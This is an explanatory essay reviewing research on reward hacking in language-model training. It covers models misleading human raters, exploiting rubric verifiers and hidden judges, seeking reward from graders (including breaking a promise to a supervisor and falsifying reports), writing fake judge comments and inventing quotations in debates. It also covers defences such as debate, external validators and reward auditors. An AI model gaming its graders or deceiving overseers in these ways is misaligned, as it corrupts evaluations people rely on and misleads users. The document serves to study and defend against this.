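The models' answers hardly became more accurate in any of these cases. In the second row, people did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so neither group was making less effort.

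The trained story model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the mistakes people look for first. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier version's program failed the evaluators' first test but passed 58% of the full set.

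This well-known result has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found that it had cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 during training. They estimate that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories. The policy usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't detect correct answers, so making the argument sound better was the main way left to raise the score.

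Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they returned to shortened stories and a reward model that didn't receive the stories as input, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the other two versions or the study with human evaluators.

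A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that common training software often shortens texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model is realistic because people can't check long documents in a limited time. The second point is reasonable to a degree, since a rater in a hurry may well skip the source. But a developer would normally try to make sure the policy has the text it needs, and the original paper didn't mention that the policy often lacked it.

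The human measurements still stand, because people did accept more wrong answers after training. For the stories, those measurements show what can happen when neither the policy nor its judge has the facts, which is a much narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. The programming result is more robust. The software had cut off about a third of the problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. However, the reward in the programming experiment came from two fixed tests, not votes. It is therefore still unclear how often ordinary training on annotators' votes makes a capable model more misleading.

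Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They distinguish this feedback from the judgments of paid annotators, who can receive instructions, source documents and more time.

Checking facts separately is one way to stop a persuasive mistake from counting as a success. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records that in July 2026 the site, formerly Chatbot Arena, began ranking models by factual accuracy as well as by people's preferences. This kind of ranking could penalise a model for inventing the statistic about the baker's flour. It would do less to discourage flattery of the kind in the GPT-4o update, because facts alone can't settle whether somebody should send an angry message or quit a job on impulse.

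## Pleasing a hidden judge compared with serving people

A separate fact-checker is useful because raters can vote for an answer that fails the fact check. The same argument seems to favour any judge that developers hide from the model. If the model can't see the judge, it can't learn the judge's preferences, so a high score should mean that the answers are better.

Keeping a judge's criteria secret while training on its scores gives very little protection against its mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable whether or not the model knows who gave the scores or why, so if the judge overrates some kind of bad answer, the model will produce more answers of that kind. Leaving a judge out of training and using it only as a test works better. But experiments published in 2026 show that even this judge can give high scores to answers that help nobody, if it has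 the same weaknesses or follows the same instructions as the judge used in training.

### When held-out judges expose a false gain

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. For a question about a child's fever, one criterion might be that the answer gives the temperature at which to call a doctor. An AI judge, the verifier, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, received the question but not the rubric.

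The researchers used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, in others. Three held-out judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained policy, the strong verifier agreed with the majority of these judges on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

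To separate real progress from exploited mistakes, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = Σ(w · N · J) / Σ(w · N)

The sums cover every criterion for 300 test questions, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three held-out judges reject the criterion, and 0 if any of them accepts it. Suppose the verifier newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the held-out judges unanimously reject only the first. The exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%.

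| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak verifier, the training score rose sharply while the held-out judges' score improved much less and then levelled off. By the end, most of the newly credited criteria were rejected by all three held-out judges. A bigger policy didn't help. In medicine, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

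The rate was already high at the first measurement, so the weak verifier was giving a lot of false credit before the policy had learned much. The rate can rise because false credits become more common or because the policy runs out of real improvements to make. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, since a single held-out judge can clear a criterion. The figures are lower bounds only if the three judges are right when they all reject something.

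Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside test that uses medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier kept almost all of its gain.

In 36% of the 53,447 false credits, the criterion asked for several things and the verifier accepted an answer that supplied only some of them. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as the right general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge may therefore make the same kinds of mistakes as a weaker one, only less often.

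Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. At each checkpoint, they gave the policy the rubric, collected its answers, and measured the probability the same policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. If training is working, the policy should come to answer as though it had seen the rubric. This measure tracked the held-out judges' score closely (the correlation was at least 0.91 in every run) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak verifier's own score kept rising until about the end of training, so it gave no indication of when to stop.

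In the same test, when the researchers gave the untrained policy the medical rubric, it scored 0.75 out of 1 with the held-out judges, higher than any trained checkpoint scored without the rubric. Hiding the rubric made it hard for the policy to meet the criteria, but it didn't stop the policy from exploiting the verifier's mistakes.

### When the hidden judge has the same weakness

The strong verifier in those runs, gpt-oss-120b, did much worse as a hidden judge in another experiment. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated it as a "gold-standard" judge, much as Gao and colleagues had used their gold reward model. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of its judgments to train smaller judges, which then supplied the rewards for training policies. The gold judge scored the policies only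 after training, on 1,000 new prompts.

Policies trained on the smaller judges that gave a score straight away mostly reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, but their scores from the hidden gold judge eventually fell, which showed that the training scores had become misleading. Larger training judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

Other judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, and the policies trained on them did well with the gold judge too. Their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from one of these policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found that all of them misled the judge instead of helping the user. A developer with only the gold scores would have missed this and concluded that the training was a great success.

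The answers also misled a third judge, GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the Llama policy won 89.6% of the time. It ranked just behind OpenAI's o3 and ahead of far more capable models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. The benchmark also used a different kind of prompt from those in training, and its judge compared answers, whereas the training judge had scored them.

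Adjusting for style didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy with a judge that compared pairs of answers, and the policy beat the benchmark's reference models more than 95% of the time. With the style adjustment, it still scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts. The researchers also rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the misleading pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

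Their follow-up experiments suggest why the trick carried over from the training judge to the gold judge. The researchers had first trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When they skipped that step and trained reasoning judges only to match the gold judge's scores, policies trained with those judges scored well with the training judge but badly with the gold judge.

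| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' final scores from gold judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 4 billion parameters, matched only its scores | 85.1 | Low |
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |

The agreement figures, where 100 means perfect agreement, come from ordinary answers that no policy had optimised. On those answers, the first two judges were nearly interchangeable. The difference probably arises because a judge that copies another's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit one judge can exploit the other in the same way. Liu and colleagues establish that access to the gold judge's reasoning caused the difference, but they don't test this explanation directly.

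The gold judge was therefore less hidden than it looked. The policy never trained on the gold judge's scores, but the training judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, so information about the gold judge's weaknesses could reach the policy through the training judge. Developers create a similar link whenever they use a large model to produce a judge's training data and then use the same model, or a closely related one, for the final evaluation.

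GPT-4.1's mistakes are harder to explain. It and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models and may have learned some of the same habits, though the experiment doesn't show this. The transfer also didn't always work, since policies that started from two Qwen models scored far below the Llama policy on the benchmark. Still, one success is enough to show that a high score from a judge with no role in training can be worthless.

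### When every judge follows the same incomplete standard

A judge can also apply its instructions correctly and still reward worse answers if the instructions leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by showing their three held-out judges pairs of answers, one from the medical policy trained on the strong verifier and one from the original model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

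The judges working without the rubric also rated the answers on a seven-point scale:

| Quality | Change after training |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The design of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or avoiding a fault. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer about a fever should mention, but they can't list every false or distracting statement an answer might contain. A policy can therefore earn credit for each of a dozen relevant points and lose nothing for a wrong dose that no criterion covers.

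The policy seems to have learned to do this. Over training, the share of criteria requiring something to be present that it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of those about correctness or avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't retrain the policy on a better-balanced rubric to confirm the cause.

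This result complicates the usual complaint that AI judges favor long, heavily formatted answers, as the human voters in RSI Arena did. The same three AI models rewarded the longer answers when they had a checklist, but marked them down almost three points for conciseness when they didn't. An AI judge's style preferences can therefore come largely from its instructions, which a developer can change more easily than the model's built-in tendencies.

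However, the judges without a rubric were told to rate conciseness, pay special attention to factual errors, and rank a short, accurate answer above a longer list with several mistakes. Part of the reversal must come from this change of standard. No patients or doctors compared the two sets of answers, so we don't know how many people would have preferred the original model. Some readers might accept a long answer to get more complete advice, but few would knowingly accept more false medical claims.

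A stronger verifier reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one, in a comparison of all four runs. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the best case, science with the strong verifier, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons against the model it started from.

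The strong verifier's policy scored higher on HealthBench, but that doesn't settle whether the policy improved. About 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards the presence of something, so the benchmark partly repeats the standard it is supposed to check. Adding more judges with the same rubric would have the same drawback, as would using a human panel that grades from a shared checklist, however large or demanding the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults, changing the weights, or revising the rubric as the policy changes.

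### When a model works out what its grader wants

A policy can exploit a judge without knowing that a judge exists, just as bacteria can become resistant to a drug without knowing about medicine. Some models also reason about their graders and act on what they believe the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that wants to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that wants to do what its developers intend.

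To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, according to which OpenAI's automated grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured the gap:

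gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because models can recognise this as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should follow the users because graders would reward that.

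Højmark and colleagues checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had deliberately trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. The method also identified the other two versions on these tasks, but on three other tests the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

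They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints aren't the model OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training continued, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps between those three changed much less. The increase was clear in some individual tests and small or uncertain in others.

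The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking that promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other version, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
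| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise close to 87% of the time even before it learned from any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and stayed dishonest when it believed only the company's leadership did. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

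Hiding the judge doesn't protect against such a model, which can act on its beliefs about the judge without seeing it. The model could guess that someone will check its answers for politeness, sources or warnings, and supply these whenever it suspects a test. A high score from a hidden judge would then show how the model behaves when it expects to be judged, but would reveal much less about how it behaves the rest of the time. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests.

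Reading the model's reasoning is only a partial remedy. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32% of their transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a related experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. Outside such tasks, it behaved as well as the ordinary version unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. Testing that model without a visible grader would have missed the bad behaviour.

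Some evidence points the other way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji tried to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. One person's course project on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every training run of this kind makes a model seek reward. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for beneficial traits, improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training hadn't covered. Benchmark scores alone can't show whether the model learned the traits or just what graders look for, though the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure.

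#### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how training can spread a trait that the reward doesn't target. They derive a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how fast a trait spreads from its correlation with reproductive success. Their version replaces reproductive success with reward. If answers with a trait tend to earn more reward, the trait becomes more common, even if the judge is indifferent to it or dislikes it. This happened to the word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. The equation's estimates closely tracked the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured in language models.

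Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents another framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. A blog post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. That would be awkward for developers, because adding variety is the standard remedy for a model that has learned a narrow trick.

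As an invented example, suppose a model can succeed on each type of task either with a trick that works only on that type or by working out what the grader wants, which works on every type. Each trick starts out 1,000 times as likely as the general strategy, and the full amount of training multiplies the odds of a strategy that always succeeds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With only one type of task, the odds of both strategies grow equally, so the trick remains 1,000 times as likely. If the developer spreads the same amount of training over ten types, each trick gets a tenth of the reinforcement and its odds grow only 2.7-fold. The general strategy's odds still grow 22,000-fold, which makes it about eight times as likely as each trick.

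*Physics of RL* reports the same trade-off in a toy model, where reward-seeking that starts out rarer can still become dominant if the training is varied enough. Redwood Research points out that how likely a way of thinking is before training affects how common it ends up, so a developer who makes reward-seeking rarer at the start can at least delay it. But the toy model assumes that reward-seeking always earns reward, and an AI that often misjudges its grader would gain less from seeking reward.

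The same reasoning might apply to feedback rounds in which the panel keeps changing. With a new panel each round, a model would gain less from learning one panel's tastes, but it would still be rewarded for working out who is judging. This is speculative, because the o3 run used automated graders and none of these experiments followed a model that learned from successive panels of people.

### What agreement between judges shows

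Approval from several judges is weaker evidence that an answer is good when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge approves 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and half of all answers are good. The odds that an answer is good are then 9 to 1 after one approval, 81 to 1 after two from independent judges, and 729 to 1 after three. Now suppose three judges respond identically half the time, because they share a weakness or an instruction, and independently the other half. Their unanimous approval raises the odds to only about 16 to 1, which is weaker evidence than approval from two independent judges.

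Training makes this worse because it selects for the training judge's mistakes as well as for quality. In Gao and colleagues' simple model of a noisy reward, if the judge's errors vary as much as the quality of the answers does, half of any rise in score is real, so a 10-point rise on the training judge's scale would mean a 5-point rise in quality. If a hidden judge's errors were just as large but unrelated to the training judge's, its score would rise by 5 points on average, matching the real improvement. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the hidden judge's score would rise by 9 points, and the developer would think that nearly all of the improvement was real.

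Mahmoud and colleagues chose held-out judges from three companies to reduce this problem, but those judges may still have shared many errors. Each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria. Each judge was also compared with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, and scored between 79 and 81 on a 100-point measure that weights passes and fails equally. The three judges' unanimous verdict scored about 80, no better than one judge's.

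If two judges were each right 80% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on only 68% of criteria. The real judges' agreement is far higher, so they probably disagree with the experts on many of the same criteria. The comparison is rough because the two sets of answers differed and the measure isn't the same as the percentage of correct verdicts. Experts also disagree with one another about as much as the judges disagreed with them, so the judges may have been right in some of the shared "errors". Even so, asking a second or third AI model seems to have added little information about what an expert would say.

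Developers also can't reliably tell from ordinary answers whether two judges have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues' two small reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often before any policy had trained on them, but only one produced policies that could fool the gold judge. It is more useful to compare judges on the trained policy's own answers and to include at least one that works differently from the others, such as a doctor who checks each claim, a program that runs the code, or a user who has tried the advice.

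People's errors can be correlated too, for example when a whole workforce is tired or when most voters prefer the longer answer. But a person who checks an answer against real-world evidence has information that none of the AI judges had. These checks are slow, so it makes sense to start with answers on which judges with different instructions disagree, such as the many medical answers that won with the rubric and lost without it. People should also check some answers that every judge liked, because the Llama policy's misleading answers would have been among them.

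## Adversaries that search for faults

People can check only a small share of a model's answers against outside evidence, so developers need to know where to look. A tester or an AI critic can point out possible faults, while someone or something else decides whether they are real. Whether this improves training depends largely on who or what makes that decision.

### Human testers and a story filter

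*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of the idea. A system built at Redwood Research was given three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no one was injured. One language model suggested continuations, and a second, the classifier, estimated the chance that each one described an injury and rejected the risky ones. Contractors hired to attack the classifier looked for injuries that it would let through.

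At first the contractors wrote passages by hand, and could submit one if they believed it contained an injury and the classifier's estimate of that chance was below 5%. GPT-3 then paraphrased the successful passages. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, people labelled the new passages and the researchers retrained the classifier on them, using nearly 19,000 new passages in all.

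| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The classifier became harder to attack, but the last row is less informative than it looks. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340, so the test could easily have missed a halving of the rate. Much of the reliability also came from a strict cut-off. The final system rejected anything with more than about a 0.2% chance of injury, including a quarter of the harmless passages, and people still liked its continuations about as much as unfiltered ones.

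Four months later Ziegler, writing as dmz in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), said that the team's first announcement had been too positive. The team had hoped to build a classifier with no failures that anyone could find, but theirs still failed on randomly chosen passages. Some failures were also serious. A colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to get the classifier to accept a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies.

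The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as a remark hinting that somebody's throat had been cut the day before. dmz doesn't blame them, because they were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury vague. He also suspects that the classifier partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks, which would make it look more robust than it was. He recommends rewarding testers for finding the worst failures and retraining the classifier much more often, so that testers can't keep reusing one trick.

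### Debate training

Human testers are slow, and a policy can produce millions of answers during training. In August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind published a method in which the policy attacks its own answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. Each round of the debate works as follows:

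1. The model reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a short critique of it.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. With six votes out of eight, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

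Training updates the model in both roles but not the judge. After training, the developers keep only the first step, so users would get the solution without a debate.

The researchers chose mathematics because they had the correct answers, which they used to measure accuracy but not to train the debaters. They chose a weak judge to imitate a future in which people or older models supervise more capable ones. On its own, the judge solved 67% of the problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

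| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. The gain was a modest two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than what happened after accuracy peaked. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas with the judge alone it soon began to fall while the reward kept rising. This stability makes debate more useful than the two-point gain alone would, because a developer without the correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't tell when to stop training.

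Without a critic, the policy learned to manipulate the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, it was writing fake judge comments into its solutions in about 90% of cases. It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Two simpler remedies made things worse. When the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, as in an ordinary feedback round, the solver learned to exploit it faster than when it saw only one. Asking for numbered steps lowered the peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell quickly. Debates with a critic that didn't learn did no better than training with the judge alone, so the critic apparently has to improve along with the solver. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver.

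### When the critic exploits the judge

In preliminary runs, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew longer, and it began to win on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that accuracy collapsed in these runs. The published results come from runs that penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

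A likely reason for the collapse is that the solver learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. If the judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones after reading a critique, right solutions earn 0.5 more on average. A harsher critic that lowers both figures by 20 points leaves that difference unchanged. But if the critic can get the judge to reject 98% of right and wrong solutions alike, the difference is zero and training no longer favors right solutions.

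A dishonest critic can still be useful for the same reason. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues the case as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They don't mind if it lies, because only the solution is kept after training, and they expect attacks to work better on solutions with real flaws. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, but the solver's accuracy rose anyway.

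Even with the word limit, the critic did not argue as a good attorney would. It pointed out real gaps, but it also quibbled over wording and demanded, in bold type and capitals, that the judge reject the solution. In one version, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material errors. By the end of training, it behaved just like the critic instructed to attack, because the reward depended only on winning.

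When the researchers weakened the judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. When the solver was allowed to reply, accuracy recovered to nearly the level of the ordinary debate with the stronger judge, although the solver's replies were also full of capital letters and accusations.

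Another experiment tested whether the critic was ignorant or the judge was hard to convince. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic on two tasks. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the true verdict, so the truth wasn't especially persuasive to this judge.

A 150-word limit stops the critic from overwhelming the judge, but some subtle errors may take longer to explain. A better safeguard would make a false objection fail however well the critic argues for it.

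### An outside validator

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has an external validator decide instead of a judge. The critic must name one specific thing that is probably wrong with an answer, rather than argue, and the validator checks it. For a short biography, the critic might pick out a date of birth, which the validator compares with Wikipedia. For a program, the critic proposes a test case and the validator runs it. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

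The method rests on a simple identity. Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if answer a to request s meets criterion c, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer meets every criterion exactly when the smallest of these values is 1. So instead of checking every criterion, the method trains a critic to find the one most likely to fail:

max over policies, min over critics: E[R(s, a, c)]

A perfect critic would make this equivalent to checking everything. A real critic misses some faults, but it saves a great deal of work.

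In eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A rival method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks, about 439,000 against 77,000. A policy trained with a conventional reward model reached 72.3%. On programming benchmarks, the method had the highest average score for both starting models, 53.2 and 56.6. Its lead was small, as the best rivals scored 52.3 and 55.9, but it used 2,000 training problems while they used about 22,000.

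Two variations on the biography experiment, with a smaller model, show what the method depends on.

| Set-up | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Critic doesn't learn | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Full method | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With random verdicts, the critic's objections were useless and the model ended slightly worse than it started. With a critic that didn't learn, the share of correct facts was highest, partly because the policy said less. Wu and colleagues found the same evasion in programming, where the fixed critic's success at exposing real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. The results with a fixed critic also show that a truthful validator isn't enough to prevent gaming, since it checks only the faults that the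 critic raises.

### Attacks on the reward model

Most feedback rounds have no Wikipedia to consult, because the reward model is the only thing that scores the answers. An adversary can attack the reward model directly, but something still has to show that a high-scoring answer is bad. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* uses a second reward model for this. Its method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker to maximise

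R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y)

R₁ is the score from the model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second model, and λ is a weight, usually above 1. The answer must also score higher on R₁ than an average answer from the starting policy. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the first model scores high and the second scores very low.

Human judges confirmed that the attacks had found bad answers in 100% of cases for one leading reward model, 83% for a second and 79% for a third. An AI judge, Llama 405B, confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the second model, perhaps partly because the attacks fooled the judge too.

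The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training votes as rejected answers, trained a new reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, but their peak quality in the simulated tests was only slightly higher. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar to one another. The process used about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

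Checking whether two reward models disagree about an answer is weaker than checking the answer against a fact. Disagreement was almost unrelated to quality among ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05) and became a useful warning only among the extreme answers that the attacker produced (−0.70). The method also can't find an answer that both models overrate, which is the problem of correlated errors again. For example, if both models learned from votes that favour flattery, both will overrate flattering answers.

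*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker, the Hacker, and a detector, the Auditor. The Hacker tries to get high scores from a reward model without being detected. The Auditor examines the reward model's internal activity just before it produces a score, and estimates the probability that the answer earned that score without exploiting a fault in the reward model.

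To train the Auditor, the researchers needed examples of dishonest answers. They ranked the Hacker's answers by a suspicion score:

S = (1 − C) · G

G measures how much more reward the answer gets than the answer people preferred. C measures whether, in the reward model's internal representations, the answer differs from the rejected one in the same way the preferred answer does. An answer with G = 2 and C = 0.9 scores 0.2, because it seems to be better in the way people wanted. An answer with the same G but C = 0.1 scores 1.8, because its extra reward comes from some other difference.

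Once trained, the Auditor reduces suspicious rewards. The policy receives the usual reward multiplied by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is honest and γ sets the severity of the reduction. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring answers, the estimates averaged 0.89 for honest answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, answers with those estimates would keep 79% and 4% of their reward. The reward model's scores for the two groups were almost identical, at 0.91 and 0.89.

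Beigi and colleagues compared their method, ARA, with several others, including their own run of Adv-RM. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Sycophancy | Cheating on coding tests | Programs that pass hidden tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
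| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA removed nearly all of the extra sycophancy and most of the cheating without making the model worse at programming. The fourth row suggests that the Hacker's examples account for only part of the benefit, and that checking each reward during training adds more. Even with ARA, cheating was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

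Bad behaviour also spread between tasks. Training a Hacker only to cheat on coding tests also raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. The defence transferred less well from coding to sycophancy. An Auditor trained on coding reduced cheating from 61.3% to 19.6%, but sycophancy only from 72.4% to 54.8%.

The Auditor learns what counts as an honest answer from the original preference data, which the researchers checked against known results for each task. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss faults that come from the preference data itself. If a panel chosen for its severity had supplied that data, the Auditor would learn to protect the panel's tastes from exploitation, which would do little for users who don't share them.

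### Matters of taste and value

All of these methods worked where something other than persuasion could settle at least part of the argument. Even in debate, the judge had no answer key but could follow a calculation and see whether a step was missing. If a user asks for advice about quitting a job and the critic objects that the reply is too encouraging, no calculation can show whether the critic is right. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective areas a judge may have much more trouble telling sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk, and they haven't yet tested debate there.

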